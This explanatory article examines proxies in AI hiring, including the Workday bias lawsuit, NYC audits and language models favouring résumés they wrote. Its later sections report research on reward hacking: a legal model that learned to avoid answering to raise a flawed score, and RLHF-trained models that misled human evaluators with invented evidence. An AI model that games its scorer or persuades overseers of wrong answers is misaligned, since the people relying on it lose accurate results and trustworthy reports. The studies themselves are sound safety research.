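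On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss this claim. CNA reports that she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its headquarters there. CNA also reports that she dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because a plaintiff had not followed the correct procedure to add it. Lin had not yet decided whether to allow a class action, although ITPro wrongly reported that the ruling meant the court would hear one.

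The decision on proxy indicators addressed only whether Hughes had permission to add that theory. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday had objected that she did not, but Lin found that an earlier order had given her permission. According to the law firm Duane Morris, Workday did not argue in that motion that the allegations themselves were too weak, so Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools penalise employment gaps or even detect them.

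An employer might argue that a résumé gap is evidence that an applicant's skills are out of date. Testing that would require comparing the job performance of people with and without gaps who have otherwise similar qualifications. If employers rarely hire people with gaps, they will have little data for the comparison.

In a statement reported by CNA, Workday says that the claims are false, that its software considers only applicants' qualifications and ignores race, age and disability, and that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. Even if the software never receives an applicant's age, it could disadvantage older people through something correlated with age, such as a graduation year. The court suggested using graduation years to work out which applicants were over 40 and should receive a notice. Workday has not published its tests in enough detail to show whether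 the software uses such clues.

Workday also says that its customers, not its tools, make hiring decisions. An employer might in turn blame the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### The statistical evidence so far

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. They argued that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex, according to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026). Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that their request included expert calculations showing that the rejection rate for Black applicants was more than 18 standard deviations from what would be expected if race made no difference.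 For women, the figure was more than 15.

These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they do not measure the size of the disparity, because the number of standard deviations also depends on the number of applications. If employers reject about 90% of applicants and each of two groups has 10,000 people, a difference of 18 standard deviations means that the rejection rates differ by 7.6 percentage points. With a million people in each group, it means that they differ by less than 0.8 points.

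They also do not establish the cause. The groups might have applied for different jobs, or the employers' recruiters might have been biased. To win a disparate impact case, the plaintiffs have to connect the disparity to a particular practice. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and could not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

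The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived very quickly, often at night or at weekends. The timing suggests that software sent them, but not that Workday's AI made the decision. An employer could have set a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, and the court has said that applicants screened only by such rules do not belong in the group bringing the age claim.

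Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Even if the two groups of employers were similar, this would be weak evidence against the plaintiffs. Most applications to any employer fail, so a few people's experiences would probably look much the same even if the software made their chances somewhat worse. A better test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants and jobs before and after employers turned the feature on.

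On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and to break up the age group of more than 15,000 people. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of them there is no evidence that its AI assessed their applications. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### What outsiders can find out

The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. Nobody outside Workday and its customers has had equivalent data on its hiring tools without a court order. The table shows what different people can learn.

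| Who | What they can learn | What they usually cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant | The result of their own application and how long it took | Whether software scored them, and how it scored others |
| An employer | How its own applicants scored and whom it hired | How the people it rejected would have performed |
| Workday | Which customers have turned on AI features, and applicants' scores if the customer agrees | Applicants' confidential data, unless a court order or the customer allows it |
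| An expert in the lawsuit | Applications and outcomes that the court makes available | Facts nobody recorded, such as ages, and the performance of rejected applicants |

The lawsuit has made some of this information public. Workday said in court that it can tell which customers have enabled AI features and that, with a customer's consent, it can find the skills-match score an applicant received. Before the case, a rejected applicant had little chance of even finding out which features existed. But after more than three years, the parties still disagree about whether the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim.

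### New York's audits

New York City tried to make this kind of information available without a lawsuit. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

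The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, or how often it gives them above-average scores. If it selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.80 (20/25). The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also does not require auditors to examine age or disability, which are central to the Workday case.

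Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Each employer decides whether its software influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

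Enforcement has also been weak, although Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Full compliance would probably expose a tool that gave women much lower ratings than men, provided the auditor knew the applicants' sex. Nobody outside Amazon can say whether it would have exposed the bias in Amazon's tool, because the size of the penalties is unknown. An audit would not have exposed the other fault Dastin's sources described, because a program that chose applicants at random would select men and women at about the same rate. Its impact ratio would be close to 1, so it would pass the audit despite being useless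 for finding good employees.

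## Language models that prefer résumés they wrote themselves

An employer can ask a language model to choose the strongest résumé from a pile. Older software counted matching keywords, whereas a language model responds to the whole text, including its style. Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested how a model judges résumés it wrote itself.

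Xu and colleagues cite 2024 surveys in which nearly 45% of job seekers had used generative AI on their résumés and 51% of companies used some form of AI in recruitment.

An employer that ranks applicants with a language model uses the model's judgement of their résumés as a proxy for ability. If the model favours a certain style, an applicant can rise in the ranking by choosing a writing tool that produces it, without being any better at the job.

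### How the experiment worked

In a paired-document test, a judge compares two documents that differ only in something that should not matter. Economists have long used such tests to study discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés under names that sounded either White or Black. Xu and colleagues instead varied who had written the text.

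The researchers started with 2,484 résumés that real job seekers in 24 occupations had posted on the website LiveCareer before language models were in wide use. They kept the 2,245 that had a usable executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. They removed this paragraph, gave the rest of the résumé to a language model and asked it for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Jobs, education and skills stayed the same. The model then saw the applicant's version and its own in random order and had to choose one, answering only "A" or "B".

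The researchers repeated this with nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. In a second test, closer to how many applicants use these tools, they told each model to polish the applicant's own summary, keeping every fact and adding nothing.

They used a regression to hold quality constant. It compares the two summaries in each pair and estimates how much authorship affects the choice after allowing for measured differences in length, vocabulary, tone, punctuation and similarity to the rest of the résumé. These controls were necessary because the word limit did not make the summaries equally long. The shortest GPT-4o-mini summary had 49 words, while half of the applicants' summaries had 50 or fewer.

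### How strongly each model preferred its own version

Xu and colleagues measure bias as the gap between two probabilities. If a model chooses its own version 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%, the bias is 82 percentage points. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) calls these gaps "self-preference rates", which makes them easy to mistake for how often a model chooses its own version.

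The table shows quality-adjusted results, calculated from the regression coefficients in the paper's latest version, dated 6 June 2026. In that version, the bias of the six larger models ranges from 67 to 82 points. Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68% to 92% in a conference abstract published in October 2025.

| Model | Chose its own new summary | Bias, new summary | Bias, polished summary |
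|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82 | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 89% | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 89% | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 28 | 26 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 56% | 12 | 3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 49% | −1 | −6 |

### Was the preferred text simply better?

A screening model might prefer its own summaries because they are clearer or more informative. The regression cannot rule this out, because it controls for a summary's style and its overlap with the résumé but not for how good a case it makes for the applicant. A model that writes from the rest of the résumé can also include facts the applicant left out of the summary. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's replacement adds a degree, a second language and experience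 as a teacher, nursing aide and receptionist. Someone who read only the two summaries could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's.

The polishing test answers much of this objection, because the models had to keep the facts the same. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 points to 49 and Qwen's from 78 to 47, so some of their original preference probably came from differences in content. But all six larger models strongly preferred the polished version.

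Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people, recruited through the research-recruitment website Prolific, to judge the summaries. Three people worked on each of six comparisons, and each person read 30 pairs without knowing who had written them. In the three comparisons with applicants' own summaries, the models chose their own versions even where the human judges had preferred the applicant's. This is direct evidence that the models were not just responding to quality as people see it, but it comes from only 30 pairs per model, and with three judges to a pair, some of the majority verdicts may have been wrong.

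Polishing is meant to make text clearer, and human employers may reward clarity too. Xu and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles and colleagues, 2025), whose title gives its main result. For most jobs, though, employers can learn little about an applicant from clear writing that software supplied. Even if the preferred summaries were better written, an employer that chose by them could still pass over the better worker.

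### Its own text, or any model's text?

In the comparisons with applicants' summaries, the machine-written version always came from the model that was judging. A model that preferred it might have been favouring its own writing or machine writing in general, so Xu and colleagues also had three models compare their own summaries with each other's.

The results were much weaker. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 15.5 points and over GPT-4o's by 12. LLaMA showed no clear preference. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own by about 18 points, and in the polishing test it favoured the other two models' versions over its own.

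The term "self-preferencing" in the paper's title therefore describes DeepSeek better than GPT-4o. Much of the bias against applicants' own writing may be a preference for the style that language models share. *AI–AI bias* (2025) reports that language models favour text written by language models in general. If the preference is for this shared style, applicants do not need to guess which model an employer uses, because any strong model would help them.

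Xu and colleagues suggest that the bias arises partly because models can recognise their own writing. They cite earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more strongly. That could explain DeepSeek's choices, but it is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's writing. Either preference could also cause problems when developers train a model on another model's scores.

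### From pairs to shortlists

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. In each run they took five applicants from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model read the ten summaries and chose four finalists. They ran this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B as screeners. On average, an unbiased model would choose two of the applicants' summaries and two of its own.

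On average across the three screeners, applicants with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the car trade. The size of the effect is ambiguous, because elsewhere Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for a gap in percentage points. A 60% advantage would mean an average shortlist of about 2.5 machine-written summaries and 1.5 human-written ones if it is a ratio, but 3.5 and 0.5 if it is a gap in percentage points.

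The shortlists are a better guide to hiring than the pairs, because a forced choice between two versions of the same applicant's résumé can make a slight preference look overwhelming. Suppose a model's scores for applicants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the style it favours adds 2 points. If the difference between its scores for two versions of the same résumé varies randomly with a standard deviation of only about 1 point, it will choose the version in that style 98% of the time. When it compares two different applicants, it will choose the one whose résumé is in that style only about 56% of the time.

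But the simulation leaves out much of what happens at a real employer. The screener saw only summaries, where style has the most influence, and not the applicants' jobs and qualifications. These summaries were also the ones written from scratch, which could contain extra facts. Real employers may use other models, combine the ranking with fixed requirements or have a recruiter review the results. If nearly all applicants use similar tools, most will gain no advantage over each other, although the few who write their own résumés may do worse.

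Xu and colleagues answer the doubt about clarity with three separate checks, but they do much less about the doubt over realism. They describe the pipeline as realistic and report that the bias appeared in every occupation, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. These results show that the simulation is consistent, but they don't show that employers' shortlists have the same bias. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) similarly treat a better score on stored data as evidence about that task, not as proof of better hiring.

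Consistent averages can also hide inconsistent decisions about individuals. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) simulated screening in which one program represented the applicant and another the employer, and compared it with screening by a single request to a model. The two procedures could pass a similar number of applications but not the same ones, and some applications that passed failed when the researchers repeated the run. The study does not establish which procedure makes better decisions.

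### Why a fairness audit would miss the preference

Bias audits such as New York's compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but a preference for machine-written text depends on which tool an applicant used. Employers rarely record this, and auditors do not ask about it.

Suppose a screening program selects 30% of applicants who used a language model and 20% of those who did not, so that using one raises an applicant's chances by half. If half of the men and half of the women used one, the program selects 25% of each group, and an audit that compares men with women finds no difference. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women used one, the program selects 26% of the men and 24% of the women. The women's rate is then 92% of the men's, a small difference that does not reveal its cause.

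Xu and colleagues propose that outside audits should also measure self-preference. An employer could have several models polish a sample of its old résumés without changing the facts, then check whether the rankings change. It would not need to know which applicants had used AI.

### Two attempts to reduce the bias

The researchers tried two remedies on the three large models. In the first, they told the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote of the large model and two small ones, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had shown little bias. The last row of the table gives the calculated result of replacing the two small models with coin tosses.

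| Bias in percentage points | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore authorship | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Vote with two coin tosses | 41 | 40 | 36 |

The vote cut the bias by more than half for all three models. Xu and colleagues write that both remedies did this, but the instruction did so only for LLaMA and reduced DeepSeek's bias by 17%.

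The vote is also less impressive than it looks, because replacing the two small models with coin tosses would halve the large model's bias. The tosses would disagree half the time, leaving the decision to the large model, and agree half the time, making the result random. This would also halve any preference the large model has for better applicants. The small models reduced the bias more than coin tosses would, but Xu and colleagues do not report how well the panel could still recognise the stronger candidate, which an employer would need to know before adopting the vote.

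### AI interviews and later job outcomes

Unlike these tests, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) followed applicants into real jobs. It was a field experiment on interviews at a recruitment company, and its results are more favourable to AI. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) identifies the company as PSG Global Solutions and reports 70,884 applications for 48 postings, all for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines.

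After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the company's AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

The AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). These increases are among all applicants, not just those hired. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would produce worse results.

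Starts and retention rose by similar percentages, which suggests that the company found a larger number of suitable people rather than better ones. Suppose 100 people start work after human interviews and 80 of them stay for 30 days. In an equally large group with AI interviews, 118 would start and about 94 would stay. So about 14 of the 18 additional people would stay, which is close to the usual rate. If the AI interviews had merely made weak applicants sound good, more of the extra recruits would probably have left or been dismissed. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* notes no significant difference in involuntary terminations, and Jabarian and Henkel's latest version of the paper, revised in September 2026, reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

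This design also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Applicants were assigned to interviewers at random, so the groups should have been equally able on average. The extra successful recruits therefore indicate how many suitable people the human interviews missed.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to consistency. In the transcripts, the AI followed a more regular structure than the recruiters did while still responding to what each applicant said, and this was associated with more information relevant to hiring. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary interview structure separately, so the experiment does not show that consistency caused the gains.

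The AI interviews also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of them, applicants rated the voice as less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the results. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice still picked the AI, perhaps because they could book an interview sooner.

The results come from one company, one kind of job and the company's own software, and 30 days is a short time to judge a recruit. Elsewhere, many applicants may not finish the interview. In *Better Together* (2025), another study of AI interviews for real jobs, only 1,108 of 4,323 invited applicants finished a 30-to-40-minute interview. People who finish may want the job more, so an employer that compared them with everyone else could mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for a benefit of the software.

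The AI in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment only asked the questions, and people judged the answers. This is good evidence that AI can collect useful information about applicants, but it does not show that a language model can rank them. Testing that would take a similar trial. An employer could randomly send some résumés to a language model and the rest to its recruiters, then compare how many good workers each method had found a year later. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says that PSG now uses random assignment when it introduces its own AI.

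## A legal model that raised its score by avoiding answers

An applicant who polishes a résumé to suit a screening model changes only one document, but a developer can use the same kind of score to train a model to write whatever the scorer rates highly.

In reinforcement learning from a score, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's score with the average for that prompt. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so training makes the last one more probable and the first two less probable. This happens even if the last response is wrong and the first is right, because training uses only the scores. GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by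 the spread of the scores, so small differences matter when the responses otherwise score alike.

The scorer can be a rule, a model or a person, and each is a proxy. A rule that checks whether a program passes two tests covers only part of what its users need. A person may miss errors, especially in a hurry. People are also too slow to score every response, so developers usually collect some human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ratings are a proxy for correctness and the reward model is a proxy for the ratings, so it inherits the raters' weaknesses.

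### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately built a bad scorer to see how a model trained with it would behave. They used Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, and yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. They instructed the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

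The score combined the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length in words. Sahoo and Shenk measured each in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped it at 3 in either direction, and added the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The score did not depend on whether the response was correct or whether it contained an answer.

The paper proves that a model that never answers can get at least as high a score as any other. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, legal terms and length with or without a final answer, so removing the answer leaves the score unchanged. A model that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes" does worse, because such a short reply scores about −1.1.

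The proof shows only that answering does not raise a model's score. Under the same assumption, a long essay scores the same with or without an answer at the end. Both versions are optimal, so the proof does not show which of them training will produce.

The limit on response length favoured essays without an answer. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, a little under 200 words, but the length score kept rising until about 308 words. A response that finished with an answer had to stop before the limit, which lowered its length score. Each word added only about 0.0045 points, but GRPO magnifies small differences.

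### What happened in training

Training used 476 questions and took just over four hours on one processor. The average score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 other questions. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 128 | 12 |
| No answer in the required form | 32 | 285 |
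| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the model mostly stopped answering. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. But that is only 23 correct answers out of 35, and on a separate set of 84 questions the trained model gave five answers, one of them right. The results do not show whether its legal reasoning, which was not much better than chance before training, got better or worse.

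Even a measure based on correctness might not have revealed the collapse. During training, Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, right answers fell from 160 to 23 and wrong answers from 128 to 12, so the average true reward would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03.

The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which claims more than the evidence supports. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training and exactly 256, the limit, by the end. The limit may have cut many of them off before they reached an answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the question, but they have not done so. Either way, training against the score produced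 long responses without a usable answer.

Accuracy fell on all 16 kinds of question, and on nine of them it fell to zero. Sahoo and Shenk single out one partial exception, a set of questions about consumer contracts, where the model still answered 45% of the time and got 35% right. They suggest that these questions already contain so much legal language that the model had less to gain by not answering. But the score counted only the words of the response, so legal language in the question did not count towards it. The model also answered 45% of the questions in the "overruling" task, though it got only 25% right. Each task had 20 questions, so the model got only two more right on consumer contracts than on "overruling", and the exception probably needs no special explanation.

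The study covers only one model, one set of weights for the score and one training run, and only 35 responses to the 320 test questions contained an answer. The fall in accuracy is still far too large to be due to chance, since the model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only four. The experiment clearly shows how the failure works. But few developers would train a legal model on a score that ignored correctness entirely, and the study did not measure how often the failure happens with more sensible scores.

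### Checks that shared the flaw

Sahoo and Shenk designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect responses that look more expert than they are. It used the same three features as the reward and depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response was rated close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

Another check tested whether citations looked plausible. A case name on its own passed if it had two parties with at least three letters each. Sahoo and Shenk's software extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all of them passed, including "Boxx v. Long" five times. The software kept only one word for each party, and Sahoo and Shenk did not look the names up in a database of cases, so some may refer to real cases.

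They propose several remedies but did not test them. The easiest are to put the answer first and to stop rewarding extra length before the response reaches the limit. A penalty for missing answers would also help, but a model could avoid it by adding a guess to the same essay. Directly rewarding correctness would address guessing, although the incentive may be weak at first. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a model that is right 56% of the time gains an average of only about 0.1 points by answering. The developers would have to weight correctness heavily for it to outweigh the style features.

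### The over-optimisation curve

On the 84-question set, the legal model's accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476. A reward with some connection to quality usually improves a model before harming it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled. They could then optimise against a small model's score while tracking the gold model's score, which they treated as the true one.

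One way to optimise is best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* responses and the scorer picks the one it rates highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the true score follows

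*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* describes the initial improvement and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors take over. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back at zero when *d* = 10. The proxy score keeps rising throughout.

The table converts *d* into the number of responses and adds a worse scorer, with *b* = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | *d* | True score, *b* = 0.1 | True score, *b* = 0.25 |
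|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

With the better scorer, selection would reach the peak at about 200 billion responses. With the worse one, increasing the number of responses from 147 to 60,000 removes a third of the improvement. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses and then used it to predict the results for 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to those results afterwards.

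Gao and colleagues found a similar formula for reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than selection did for the same change in score, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Developers often penalise moving away from the starting model. In these experiments the penalty gave no higher true score than stopping earlier would have, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

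The regressional mechanism, one of Goodhart's four, cannot by itself explain why the true score fell, because independent, bell-shaped noise in the proxy only makes that score rise more slowly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

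A developer also needs to know how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concludes that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds this logarithm, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks harm.

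More feedback raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a simplified mathematical model, and it fitted closely when they tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons. A large reward model again judged the results, so neither this study nor Gao and colleagues' shows where the curve would turn if people were the judges.

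### Training on human approval

Wen and colleagues did ask people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained another to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of the same task and the other on general preferences from a public website. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

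They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong outputs as right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
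| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The answers became more consistent and used invented evidence more convincingly. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed those too. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance.

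Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard training process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the software had cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to its first 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded, not on whether they were correct.

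Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore made a large difference, but the newer model or the request to reason first also mattered.

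In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that withholding the passage imitated raters who have no time to check it. Some raters are rushed, but that does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The paper also mentioned neither restriction.

The critique does not refute all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that the evaluators' errors weren't real. They also did not retrain the programming model. The software cut off only about a third of the problems in that experiment, and they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of its result. The experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce persuasive errors when neither the model nor the scorer can check the answer, but weak evidence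 that ordinary training does so when both can.

### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

A developer can also optimise a score without training the model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting the prompt it receives with every task. All three methods can exploit the same flaw in a scorer. If the scorer favours long responses, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the longest responses, and rewriting the prompt can add an instruction to elaborate.

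Wahi gives an example from a system in commercial use for identifying defects, in which one language model judged a second model's explanations. An edit to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the second model use vocabulary the judge favoured. The system did not become more precise at identifying defects.

To compare the methods, Wahi calculated how they would affect an imaginary model with five possible outputs. The outputs' true values range from 0 to 0.9, and the average before optimisation is 0.31. In one version, the scorer overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces. In the other, it overrates a worthless output that the model produces half the time. The table includes some values calculated from Wahi's formulas.

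| Method | Rare flaw, best average value | Rare flaw, final average value | Common flaw, final average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selecting outputs | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the flaw is rare, rewriting the prompt looks safest, because Wahi assumed that a prompt can shift the model's behaviour only by a limited amount. When the flaw is common, that limit gives almost no protection, because even a small shift is enough to produce the worthless output. The same applies to a limit on divergence, which restricts how much a model changes but not whether it gets worse.

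These numbers are not a ranking of the methods. They come from simple formulas rather than real language models, and the final values depend on where Wahi stopped each calculation. Wahi concludes that no method is safest in general, because the danger depends on which flaws the scorer has and which of them the method can reach.

The methods differ in what a developer can inspect afterwards. Anyone can read a prompt and restore the old version, although the effects of even a short edit may be hard to foresee. Selection leaves the original model intact, and a developer can examine the rejected outputs. Training can change millions of parameters, and those changes are much harder to interpret. Developers also combine the methods, so a flaw can pass from one to the next. A prompt may make the flaw more common, selection may favour it, and training on the selected outputs may then make it permanent.

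### A training loop that detected a misleading score

Automated optimisation sometimes stops when a score is no longer useful. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which AI agents ran training experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help. The model had to solve logical puzzles for a public competition. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried changes to the data or training method, and a planning agent used the results to set the direction of the next round.

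The system had two measures of progress, an internal development score and the competition's public leaderboard score. After the second round, both were 0.84. In the third, the agents raised the development score to 0.93, largely by training the model on equation puzzles, its most obvious weakness. The leaderboard score rose only to 0.85.

The agents also tried giving the equation puzzles less weight. The model's internal score on those puzzles fell, but its leaderboard score did not. For the final round, the system revised its instructions to ask for changes that might lower the development score but improve the leaderboard score. The development score dropped to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86, which put the model eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The leader scored 0.87.

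Shi and colleagues present the change of strategy as a discovery by the system, and the agents did work out that the equation puzzles were not what was holding the model back. But people had already written rules that the agents could not alter. Under these rules, the leaderboard score took precedence over the development score, and the planning agent had to use the gap between them to judge how reliable the development score was. People had also fixed the starting point for every experiment, so results from different rounds were comparable, and an eighth agent in each round reran the unchanged version to measure random variation.

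Sahoo and Shenk's training run also recorded whether each answer was right. Their procedure gave accuracy no weight and had no rule for responding when it failed to rise with the score, so training continued to the end.

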